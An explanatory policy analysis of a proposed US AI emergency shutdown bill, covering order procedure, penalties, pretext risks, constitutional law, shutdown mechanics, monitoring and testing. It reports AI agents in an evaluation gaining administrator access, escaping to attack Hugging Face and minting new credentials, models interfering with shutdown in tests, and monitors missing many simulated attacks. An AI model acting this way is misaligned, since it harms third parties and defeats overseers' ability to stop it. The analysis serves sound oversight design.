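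Congress could give more than one of these decision-makers a role, for example by letting an agency order a short stop and requiring a judge to approve anything longer. Under the Lieu-Moran bill, a judge would become involved only if somebody went to court.

### An emergency order from start to finish

Suppose the secretary issues an order under the Lieu-Moran bill at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would produce this timetable:

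| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Before 1 March | The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred |
| 1 March, 9 a.m. | The order takes effect |
| As soon as practicable | The developer preserves the model weights and operating records, warns users, and confirms that it has obeyed |
| 3 March, 9 a.m. | Last chance for the developer to ask the secretary to reconsider; the order stays in force meanwhile |
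| 8 March | Last day for the secretary to answer a request made on 3 March; silence counts as refusal |
| 30 April | Last day for the developer to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| No deadline | The secretary audits the developer's compliance and reports to Congress; the court rules |

After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown even if both objected. The bill sets no standard of proof for the secretary's determination and does not require the order to include reasons. A developer might have to write its petition without knowing exactly what it had to rebut, while its engineers were carrying out the order.

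The same secretary would then decide whether the order had been a mistake. A well-run department might use those five days to correct an error, but a secretary who did not want to admit one could let the deadline pass.

The developer probably would not have to wait for the secretary's answer before going to court. Under the bill, the developer "may" petition the secretary, and there is no earliest date for a court petition. The developer could therefore go to the D.C. Circuit on 1 March and ask the judges to suspend the order. The law would be better if it stated this right explicitly, because the government might argue that the developer must petition the secretary first.

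Only the developer can use either route. A hospital that depended on the model would have to rely on general administrative law, and the government might dispute the hospital's right to sue. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June directive ended before a court decided what legal options a customer has.

The bill also sets no expiry date for an order. The order of 1 March would still be in force a year later unless the secretary withdrew it or a court cancelled it. The bill doesn't set a standard for restarting the system either, so the developer could fix the original problem and still have no right to switch the system back on.

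This would give officials a lot of bargaining power. Before Commerce lifted its June restrictions, Anthropic made promises that went well beyond fixing the jailbreak. Those promises may have been sensible, but officials should not be able to keep a repaired system offline until its developer agrees to unrelated demands.

The report to Congress has no deadline either, so Congress might not receive it until after the order has ended. The report must describe the secretary's determination, the actions ordered and the company involved, but it need not cover whether the shutdown worked or how it affected users.

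### What defying an order would cost

A developer could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The penalty in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*.

A company at the bill's $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. The maximum daily penalty is about 15 times that, so 25 days of defiance could cost the company a year's revenue. Anthropic put its annual revenue run rate at $47 billion in May 2026, or about $129 million a day. The maximum daily penalty is about 16% of that daily revenue.

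The penalty might therefore be too small to deter the largest developers. Suppose an order took all of the larger company's models offline, and the company normally kept 40% of its revenue after paying to run them. Obeying would cost it about $52 million a day in lost profit, while defying the order would cost at most $20 million a day. At the same margin, the maximum penalty would exceed the lost profit only if the affected models brought in less than $50 million a day in revenue, or about $18 billion a year.

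A large company would probably obey anyway. The secretary could refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a district court to enforce the order, and executives who ignored a judge could go to jail for contempt. But going to court takes time. Imposing the penalty would too, because the secretary would first have to give the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The secretary would also have to take the company's good faith into account.

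The company might also demand a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. The company's argument would be weaker because defying an AI shutdown order, unlike fraud, is not an old common-law wrong, but it could still delay the penalty.

Congress could set the maximum at $20 million or the affected system's revenue for that day, whichever is higher. Smaller companies would face the same maximum as now, and a large company could not profit by keeping the system running.

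Under the existing penalty, a company near the revenue threshold could owe $1.2 billion if it defied an order for the 60 days it had to petition a court. It would almost certainly obey the order before challenging it. An emergency law should achieve this, but immediate compliance also means that a bad order would do most of its damage before a judge reviewed it.

### The danger of a pretext

The overreach objection is most serious when officials have a reason to dislike a company. The bill's broad definitions would make it easier to misuse the power in the way Adam Thierer warned about. Every large developer will probably eventually have an agent that leaves a step out of its log, which is arguably a covered incident. An official who wanted to punish one developer could act on its incident and overlook a similar incident at a rival.

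The official might be able to make a company drop a lawsuit or stop criticising the government without issuing an order, just by mentioning in a phone call that the department was considering one.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 9 March the company filed two court cases.

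In the first case, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that officials had retaliated against it for publicly criticising the government's position, which would violate the First Amendment.

The second case, about a separate legal basis for the label, went to the D.C. Circuit, which would also review shutdown orders under the Lieu-Moran bill. On 8 April three judges there refused to suspend the label while the case continued. They accepted that Anthropic would probably be harmed in the meantime, but gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during a war.

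The two rulings are good evidence for the overreach objection, although both were preliminary and neither was about shutting a model down. One judge thought officials had probably used a security label to punish a critic, and the D.C. Circuit left a version of the label in place for the time being. A developer that received a shutdown order for the wrong reasons could not count on that court to suspend the order quickly.

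The government's lawyers also argued in their filings that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation if the company disapproved of how the military was using them. The government therefore regarded a developer's ability to switch off a model as a danger, but the Lieu-Moran bill would require developers to keep that ability, with no exception for models that the military relies on.

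The evidence that the June directive was more retaliation against Anthropic is weak. Amazon's researchers had found a real jailbreak, the White House had also pressured OpenAI, and Commerce withdrew its restrictions after 18 days.

Critics have accused the administration of using emergency and security powers for other purposes too. The Energy Department invoked the Defense Production Act to order a long-closed California oil pipeline to restart, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Uses Iran War to Justify Ramming Through Policy Changes*. In the same article, Representative Gregory Meeks accused the White House of using "the veneer of an emergency declaration" to bypass Congress on arms sales. Some of these decisions may have been justified, since relying on foreign oil can be a security risk.

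The administration has also stopped work on offshore wind projects, which is closer to an AI shutdown because an official halts a private business on security grounds. *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026), from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, found that officials had offered limited explanation of how such actions would reduce a security risk. It also found little case law on how far judges may question security claims when they review an agency's decision, although courts have recently been willing to probe such claims.

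Reporting to Congress would be a weak check on a president who wanted to keep an order in force. The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by resolution without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court later held that such resolutions are subject to the president's veto. Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump’s Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) concludes that in practice Congress needs a veto-proof majority, a situation that Justice Neil Gorsuch called "a one-way ratchet". Unlike the emergencies law, the Lieu-Moran bill defines an incident and provides for court review. But Congress would still need a new law to end an order that the secretary wanted to keep.

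### Earlier fights over shutting down networks

In June 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a cybersecurity bill that would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order operators of critical networks to protect those networks. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 of the Communications Act already gave the president broader powers. The bill's emergency measures would have ended after 30 days unless the government renewed them, a limit that the Lieu-Moran bill lacks.

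In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests. The next month, the senators introduced a new version that explicitly denied the president any authority to shut down the internet. Neither version became law. The nickname "kill switch" was unfair because the bill was about protecting networks, but its sponsors never got rid of it. Lieu and Moran chose the name themselves, and it describes their bill more accurately.

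The government has a procedure for cutting off mobile phone service, Standard Operating Procedure 303. Officials adopted it in 2006, mainly for cases where someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. State or federal officials ask for the shutdown, and a national coordination centre questions them to check that the shutdown is necessary before contacting the phone companies. The procedure also covers how to restore service.

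A shutdown law for AI could copy the outside check and the plan for restoring service, but it should not copy the secrecy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued to obtain the text, but in 2015 the D.C. Circuit largely sided with the government. The public therefore cannot see the questions that are supposed to prevent an unjustified shutdown.

In August 2011, BART, a public transit agency in the San Francisco area, cut off mobile service in some of its stations for about three hours to disrupt a protest over a police shooting. BART controlled the equipment, so it did not need anyone's approval. After heavy criticism, it adopted a policy that allowed such shutdowns only in extraordinary circumstances.

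The BART case supports the claim that officials will sometimes use a safety power for convenience. But shutting down mobile service cuts off everyone in the area, including people trying to call an ambulance, while people who lose one AI model can usually switch to another. A wrongful order against a single model would therefore normally do less damage to free speech, unless officials used one incident to threaten every major developer.

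### What the Constitution allows

The government must normally offer a hearing before it deprives someone of property, but emergencies are an old exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), coal producers challenged a law that let federal inspectors order mining to stop at once if it posed an immediate danger to the public or an imminent threat of serious environmental harm. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the need for speed justified acting before a hearing and the mining company could get a prompt one afterwards. The Court accepted that officials would sometimes make mistakes.

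The mining law protected companies better than the Lieu-Moran bill would. Officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and an order to stop mining expired after 30 days unless they held a public hearing at or near the mine. The Lieu-Moran bill also sets a five-day limit, but an unanswered request counts as refused and the shutdown order never expires. Mining inspectors had to find a present or imminent danger. The bill lets the secretary order an AI shutdown once an incident has happened, although the response must be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy".

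Judges would probably still uphold the bill's basic procedure, because a developer can go straight to the D.C. Circuit. They would have more reason to strike down an individual order that continued for months after the danger had passed.

How free speech law applies is less settled. In a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Other judges may disagree, and users may have their own right to receive information.

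Even if the First Amendment protects chatbots' answers, courts would probably uphold an order to stop an AI system from hacking. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the reason for it was unrelated to the books' content. An order prompted by a chatbot's criticism of the president would be very different, because it would be based on the content of the chatbot's answers.

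The First Amendment also limits threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. That rule could apply to the phone call in the earlier example, but the company would need evidence of what the official said and might prefer to give in quietly.

The worst free-speech problem in the Lieu-Moran bill is that the secretary could order a developer to suspend individual users. The developer would have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the developer's own terms of service. After a covered incident, an emergency order could include any action that the developer must be able to take.

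An official could therefore argue that, after one company's agent misbehaves, the secretary may order the company to cut off a particular journalist who might break its terms of service. The proportionality requirement should prevent this, and a court would probably reject the order. But the bill doesn't let the journalist petition the secretary, and the company might not bother to petition for one customer. Congress could limit the power to accounts that contributed to the incident and let their owners appeal.

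### Safeguards a drafter could add

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told the Associated Press in September that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). A shutdown law drafted in the week after a disaster would probably have fewer limits than one drafted now. Fox News reported that Rand Paul told reporters AI regulation needs evidence from people in the industry and a debate about its structure. His demand is reasonable for the limits on shutdown orders, because a missing sentence there could leave a company shut down indefinitely.

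The most valuable safeguard would be for every shutdown order to expire after seven days unless a judge confirms it. Similarly, federal wiretap law lets officials start listening without a judge's approval in some emergencies, but they must apply for it within 48 hours and stop if the judge refuses. To have a shutdown order confirmed, the government would have to show that an incident had occurred and that the danger continued. If the danger lasted, the government could ask the judge for extensions of up to 30 days each.

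The Lieu-Moran bill also allows seven days for the developer and the secretary to complete the petition process. Existing court procedure can take much longer. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic had been in court for 30 days when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label. A company earning $129 million a day would lose about $900 million in revenue if it had to take everything offline for seven days, and nearly $3.9 billion if it had to do so for 30 days.

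A quick hearing also has risks, because a judge with a week to understand classified technical evidence might lift the shutdown order on a dangerous system or simply trust the government. Independent assessors like those in the FRONTIER Act could give the judge a second opinion.

A precise law would also help courts limit the power. In *Renewable NW v. Hegseth*, a federal court considered the Defense Department's reviews of whether construction projects threaten national security. Congress had defined an unacceptable risk in the statute, so the court could compare the department's conduct with that definition. It called the review "not a black box" and granted a preliminary injunction against the department. A judge would find it harder to check the government's conduct against a phrase like "another high-stakes context" in the Lieu-Moran bill.

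Officials should also have to give the developer their reasons when they issue the order and publish a summary within a few days. The summary could leave out classified details and security flaws that attackers might use, but it should describe the incident and what the developer has to fix. The order would end once the developer showed it had made the repairs. The Lieu-Moran bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. That makes sense for trade secrets, but Congress should make clear that the exemption doesn't let the department withhold its own reasons.

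Compensation is harder to design. Courts seldom require the government to pay a business that it orders to stop a dangerous activity, so Congress would have to create a right to compensation. If a model earned $20 million a day and a court found that an order had unlawfully stopped it for 14 days, the developer might claim up to $280 million. Paying for every shutdown that later proved unnecessary would be a mistake, because some orders will be reasonable on the evidence available at the time. It would also be unfair to pay a developer whose carelessness caused the incident.

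Compensation might not make officials more careful, either. The Treasury usually pays court judgments against the government from a general fund, so a wrongful order would cost Homeland Security little. Congress could take the money from the department's own budget, but then officials might hesitate in a real emergency. Congress could also reserve some of the compensation for customers, since a payment to the developer would not automatically reach a business that had to close for two weeks.

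Congress could also put an end date on the shutdown authority. The evaluation programme in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter. Three years might be better for an emergency power over a technology that changes this quickly. The government would then have to show how it had used the power, and if Congress disapproved, it could let the power lapse without overriding a veto.

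## Building a shutdown capability and proving that it works

A lawful and justified shutdown order can still fail if the developer cannot carry it out. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is "no single plug to pull", because a powerful AI system runs on many computers at once.

### The steps of a shutdown

If a developer's agents start breaking into hospital computers, the developer first has to notice. Its own monitoring might raise an alarm, or a hospital might phone.

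It then has to work out which model is responsible and where that model is running. A popular model runs as thousands of copies in several data centres. Staff may also be using versions that the public never sees, including *checkpoints*, which are versions saved during training. Any copy missing from the developer's list will probably keep running.

Next, the developer stops inference. This has to include tasks already under way, because an agent can work for hours on one instruction.

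Cutting off customers is a separate step. If customers can still send requests, the software that manages the data centre may automatically start new copies of the model to answer them. But cutting off customers would not stop agents that the developer runs itself, such as those OpenAI ran in July.

The developer also has to revoke the agents' credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let them into other systems. An agent can write an ordinary program and leave it on someone else's computer, where it will keep running after inference stops. Without working credentials, the program can do much less. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" based partly on this idea. An operator can halt one request, one agent or a customer's whole account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it,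 but this is the seller's own claim.

Revoking an AI agent's credentials may not cut off its access. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes agents that could create new administrator credentials for themselves, so cancelling the old ones would not have kept them out.

Some copies of a model run on other companies' computers. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds. A developer needs a way to stop those copies remotely, or a contact at the cloud company who will answer at any hour. It cannot stop copies of open-weight models on strangers' computers.

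The developer should also save the weights and logs for investigators, because engineers can easily destroy evidence by wiping a compromised computer too soon. It then has to store the weights securely so that nobody restarts the model by mistake. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

Finally, the developer has to confirm that everything has stopped. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July they found that they had missed a checkpoint from that family. They shut it down too. It had little traffic and may have been harmless.

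### What the bill requires at each step

The U.S. House text of the Lieu-Moran bill lists four things a developer must be able to do, and these cover the middle of a shutdown better than its beginning.

| Step | What the bill requires |
|---|---|
| Notice the problem | No monitoring; only a report within 15 days of learning about a covered incident |
| Find the model and its copies | Nothing explicit |
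| Stop inference | First capability: stop inference |
| Cut user access | Second capability: end user access. Third capability: suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use |
| Revoke agents' credentials | Nothing explicit; possibly part of the fourth capability, to "shut down" the technology |
| Reach copies on partner clouds | Nothing explicit; possibly part of the first and fourth capabilities |
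| Preserve weights and logs | Required after an emergency order |
| Confirm the stop | Required after an emergency order; the secretary then checks |

The bill lists "shut down" separately from stopping inference but doesn't define it. If the two mean the same thing, the fourth capability adds nothing. Klaassen and Frazier also think it's unclear what the proposed kill switches would shut off. Congress could define a shutdown as stopping every copy the developer can reach, including those on partner clouds, and revoking the credentials of its agents.

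The third capability works only if a developer knows enough about its users, which Anthropic did not in June.

The homeland security secretary would have to issue the binding rules within 90 days of enactment, but the voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown would not be due until day 180. Companies might therefore have to build the capability before the government publishes those standards. The bill sets no limit on how long a shutdown may take and requires no drills. The secretary could try to add both by rule, though a company might argue in court that the bill does not give the secretary that power.

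There is also an exemption for a "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This sensibly encourages companies to look for faults, but because the 30 days start only on discovery, a company that never tests its switch keeps the full 30 days. The exemption also covers violations of emergency orders, so a developer whose switch failed during an attack might avoid any penalty by repairing it within 30 days. Congress could limit the exemption to defects that a company finds in its own tests and reports before an emergency.

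Officials would probably not find the defect first, because the bill requires an audit only after a developer has confirmed that it obeyed an emergency order. The secretary could investigate a company at other times, but would not have to.

### How late detection limits everything else

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible, so even a shutdown switch that worked in one second would have been used nine days late. By then Hugging Face had already ended the attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the breach affected its data.

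OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the company's research network. Staff correctly traced the activity to an evaluation, but the on-call team said there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents crashed an internal service by overloading it. Staff took the service offline, found that the agents had gained administrator access, and fixed some weaknesses. They let the hacking tests resume on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

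OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation two weeks before the attack. They had an alert and a way to act on it, but they misjudged how serious the alert was. OpenAI has since changed its rule, and now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If OpenAI had classed the 27 June alert as severe, it should have led to a pause under that rule, because the activity was real.

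OpenAI is also working on tools that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the alert. It says its current monitoring, in which an AI system reads the reasoning agents write down as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company already knew what the breach looked like when it made the claim, so the claim is weaker evidence that the system would catch a different kind of attack.

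Results from Anthropic suggest that monitoring still misses many attacks. According to Axios, the company tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20, so it must have caught the other 12 only sometimes. Anthropic's headline figure of 50% therefore seems to count any attack the monitoring caught at least once. If each attack went through all ten trials, the average chance of catching one in a single trial was between 23% and 47%.

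In the earlier invented example, people noticed the danger in time in 90% of cases, and the shutdown succeeded about 80% of the time overall. If they notice in only 23% to 47% of cases and the other steps work as well as before, the success rate falls to between 20% and 42%. Perfect shutdown machinery would raise that rate by less than half a percentage point. Ordinary malfunctions may be easier to catch than attacks designed to test the monitoring, and a developer can have other ways of noticing danger. Still, a bill that requires a switch but no monitoring leaves out the step with the most room for improvement.

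A duty to monitor customers' agents would require developers to inspect their customers' work, and a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to object. Congress could require automatic monitoring but let developers' staff read the records only after an alert.

### Whether a government order could come in time

Adam Thierer told Reason that it was "very unlikely" that the government could "immediately" use a law like this one to deal with cyber intrusions. This summer's events mostly support him. In June, Fable went offline about four and a half hours after the Commerce Department's letter, even though officials knew which company to contact and the company obeyed. In July, officials would not have known whom to order until the 20th. The Lieu-Moran bill would also require the secretary to consult two other officials before issuing an order.

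Supporters of government kill switches describe a similar problem. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* warns that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. It adds that governments have no infrastructure for responding to an AI emergency. ControlAI sees this as a reason to build it, while Thierer doubts it would be fast enough.

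The best reply to Thierer is that a tested shutdown switch is useful no matter who decides to use it. The developer will often be the first to know of an emergency, and it can act without waiting for an order. But this reply only supports requiring developers to build and test the switch. The case for letting governments order its use depends on emergencies that last long enough for officials to act, or in which the company refuses to act. Such emergencies are possible. The Hugging Face attack lasted more than two days, so an order that took five hours could have prevented much of it if anyone had known where to send it.

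Another of Thierer's objections does apply to the capability duty. He expects companies to meet only the government's minimum standard instead of competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". This is a danger if the standard is a checklist, but less so if outsiders measure how well each switch works and publish the results, because customers could then compare companies. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, a software company, told ITPro that a kill switch would lead organisations to trust controls they can verify instead of vendors' claims. Under the Lieu-Moran bill, this would happen only if Congress required publication, because the bill protects companies' nonpublic submissions from disclosure.

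### What trading firms already have to do

Stock trading is the closest regulated precedent. Trading software acts on its own, faster than people can follow, and regulators require firms to be able to control it.

In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, adopted the market access rule (rule 15c3-5). It requires brokers that connect directly to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply. A limit that automatically blocks further orders works much like a kill switch, though the rule does not mention one.

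Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had been subject to the rule for a year when its software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million.

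Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Technicians also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers.

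Knight's compliance staff had checked that the existing controls worked as intended, but not what would happen if the software that sent the orders went wrong. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. An AI developer could make the same mistake by certifying that it has a shutdown procedure without checking that it works.

The case is also better evidence that companies neglect their controls than Lieu's examples are. Knight bore the loss itself, so it had a strong commercial reason to be able to stop its own trading, but it still could not do so in time. An AI developer whose system mainly harms other people has less reason to be careful. But Knight also shows that a legal duty may not be enough. According to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013), the SEC fined Knight $12 million. That was less than 3% of what the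 company had already lost.

The European Union's rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called technical standard 6, adds detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. It requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, lets a firm combine switches and procedures instead of using one button, as long as a single decision can withdraw all of the firm's orders or any group of them.

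Several of the EU's other requirements would translate fairly directly into rules for AI developers.

| What a trading firm must do | What an AI developer could do |
|---|---|
| Trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client | Trace each agent's actions to a model copy and an account |
| Produce a real-time alert within five seconds of the event | Meet a time limit for automatic alerts |
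| Test its controls every year at twice the busiest message traffic of the past six months | Test the switch every year at twice peak traffic |
| Have a policy on when to use the kill functionality | Write down when staff must stop a model and who decides |
| Make sure the regulator can always reach monitoring staff, and test the contact procedures | Keep an emergency contact for officials, cloud companies and other developers |

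The requirement about contacts would address ControlAI's worry about reaching the right people, and it would cost very little.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues to have a kill switch. A venue must be able to cancel a firm's orders if the firm asks because a technical problem prevents it from cancelling them itself, or after the regulator suspends the firm. A cloud company could similarly shut down an AI developer's systems if the developer had lost control of them. The Lieu-Moran bill does not provide for this.

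The comparison with trading has limits. Share orders pass through fairly few venues, while an AI agent can act on almost any computer connected to the internet. A broker can measure its exposure in dollars and set a limit, but no single number shows that an AI system is becoming dangerous. Some AI models have interfered with shutdown instructions in tests, and researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios. Stopping a broker mostly affects the broker and its clients, who can trade elsewhere, while a hospital that has built its work around one model may not be able to switch quickly.

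In both fields, a shutdown does not undo what has already happened. The EU's kill functionality cancels only unfilled orders. When Knight stopped, it still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions. Stopping an agent will not restore a database it has already deleted.

Even detailed rules need consistent enforcement. In February 2026, eight years after MiFID II took effect, ESMA (2026) issued new guidance because national supervisors still differed in how they oversaw firms' controls and testing.

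### How a switch can fail or cause harm

If nobody has rehearsed a shutdown, the switch may fail simply because the engineer who built it has left, the emergency password has expired, or the company opened a data centre last month and nobody added it to the list. The Kiteworks survey suggests that rehearsal is uncommon, at least among companies that use AI.

Under the EU's trading rules, yearly stress tests must not affect live trading. AI developers could similarly practise shutdowns on a separate copy of their system. This would be safe, but it would miss forgotten checkpoints, which exist only on the real system. Developers should therefore also run some live drills. They could start by stopping one version of a model at a quiet hour and moving its users to another.

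People can also trigger a shutdown by mistake, sometimes during a drill. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had no plan for a false alarm. An AI developer could require two people to approve a full shutdown, which might delay it by a minute or two. It could also rehearse restarting the model as carefully as stopping it.

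Automatic triggers need more care. If a developer handles 10 million agent sessions a day and its monitoring wrongly flags one in 100,000, it will get 100 false alarms a day. Few people would notice if each false alarm paused a single agent, but the service would be useless if each one shut down the model.

An attacker could also take over the switch. In 2017 hackers got into the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and stopped the plant, apparently by accident. With the same access, they might have disabled the system, leaving the plant unprotected. Someone who took over an AI developer's switch could likewise cut off every customer, or quietly disable the switch before misusing the model.

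The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The headline is too strong. Developers can already turn off their hosted models, as Anthropic showed in June, so the law would not create a new target. The Lieu-Moran bill also leaves the switch with the company, which is safer than giving the government a remote connection to every large developer.

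But the article's scenario describes a real design problem. In July, agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems, and a shutdown switch that depended on those systems might have failed. The switch should run on separate computers, with separate passwords, where the model has no access. After the attack, OpenAI similarly concluded that a company needs several independent controls and should expect a capable model to attack them.

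Giving a second organisation its own switch would make a failed shutdown less likely but a hijacking more likely. If each of two switches has a 10% chance of failing when people need it, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if attackers have a 1% chance of taking over each switch in a given year, the chance that they take over at least one is about 2%. The second switch is probably worth the added risk for a model that could do catastrophic damage, but it may not be for one that mainly runs hospital schedules.

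A 2024 proposal to put remotely controlled licences on AI chips raised the same security problem on a larger scale. Slashdot read the proposal as warning that a badly built chip switch could become a target for cybercriminals. The trading rules again offer sensible precautions, requiring firms to limit how many people have critical access, track what those people do, and simulate a cyberattack on their systems every year.

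### What a convincing test would measure

The time to a full stop should be measured from the first sign of trouble until the last copy stops. An average would obscure the slowest copies, which matter most. If 9,990 copies stop within two minutes and ten keep running for a week, the average is about 12 minutes. The developer should also report separately how long it took to notice the problem, decide to stop the model and stop it, so that slow detection is visible even if the switch is fast. Most staff should not know when the test is coming, because advance warning could make detection faster than it would be in a real emergency.

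The share of copies reached is harder to measure, because a developer that checks only the copies on its own list will always find that it reached nearly all of them. An outside tester could start, say, 50 harmless marked copies in places the developer doesn't know about. If the shutdown reaches 47 of them, the tester can estimate that it reaches about 94% of all copies. If there were 10,000 real copies, about 600 would still be running.

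If a shutdown reached all 50 marked copies in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no failures in *n* tries, this upper limit is about 3/*n*. To show that the shutdown reaches at least 99% of copies, the tester would need about 300 marked copies and no misses. The estimate would also be too optimistic if the marked copies were easier to find than the forgotten ones.

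Outside testing is worth the effort because it can find weaknesses that a company has missed. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A public summary could report the results without describing weaknesses that haven't been fixed.

The test should also measure how often the switch stops a system that was working properly (a false activation) and how long the developer takes to restore service. Testers could mix harmless alerts with realistic ones to see whether staff can tell them apart. A developer that shut down its model at every alarm would get an excellent stopping time, so testers must report the number of false activations alongside it.

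## Choosing between slowing, restricting and fully shutting down a system

Most faults in an AI system don't justify stopping it for everyone. If criminals find a way to make a model write phishing emails, its developer can block such answers without cutting off the hospitals and accountants who use it. A *graduated response* matches the measure to the danger, from slowing a system to shutting it down.

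The Lieu-Moran bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase that probably comes from *Deployment corrections*, a think-tank paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023). *Deployment corrections* describes how a developer could restrict a model that turned out to be dangerous after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams listed many mild measures partly because they thought companies would act more readily if they had options short of a shutdown.

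### What each measure is good for

| Measure in the bill | Danger it fits | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling: slowing the model or giving it less computing power | Harm that grows with volume, such as mass disinformation | Heavy users, such as companies running many agents |
| Limiting access | Misuse by people the developer can identify | Innocent users who fall under a broad rule |
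| Disabling one capability | Danger from one function, such as running code | People with a legitimate use for that function |
| Suspending the system | A serious fault that engineers expect to fix | All users, for a while |
| Moving users to a backup or an earlier version | A fault in the newest version | Users whose work needs the newest version |
| Full shutdown | A system that gets around lighter measures | All users, perhaps for good |

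Throttling does little against a harm that requires only one answer from the model. Cutting the model's speed to a tenth severely hampers a campaign that depends on a million fake messages, but a usable pathogen design is just as dangerous if it arrives an hour later. Against that danger, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the model's outputs, which is a way of disabling one capability.

Limits on access do less damage if safety-critical customers can stay connected. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company cuts the number of requests its customers can make per hour but exempts users such as emergency services. In another, the company fears that attackers will break into the exempt accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

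Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault. In a third scenario, a model secretly takes over other customers' requests to get more computing power. The company shuts it down and won't replace it with an older model until it knows whether the older ones could do the same.

Presumably a developer that suspends a system, instead of shutting it down, expects to restart it.

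### What officials must do and what they need only consider

The graduated measures are optional. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the homeland security secretary "shall consider" requiring them when writing the rules on what developers must be able to do, and must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the four capabilities the rules must include are all ways of stopping the system or cutting off users. Anadolu Agency reported that companies would have to be able to reduce a system's computing power and disable individual capabilities, but that is true only if the secretary requires it.

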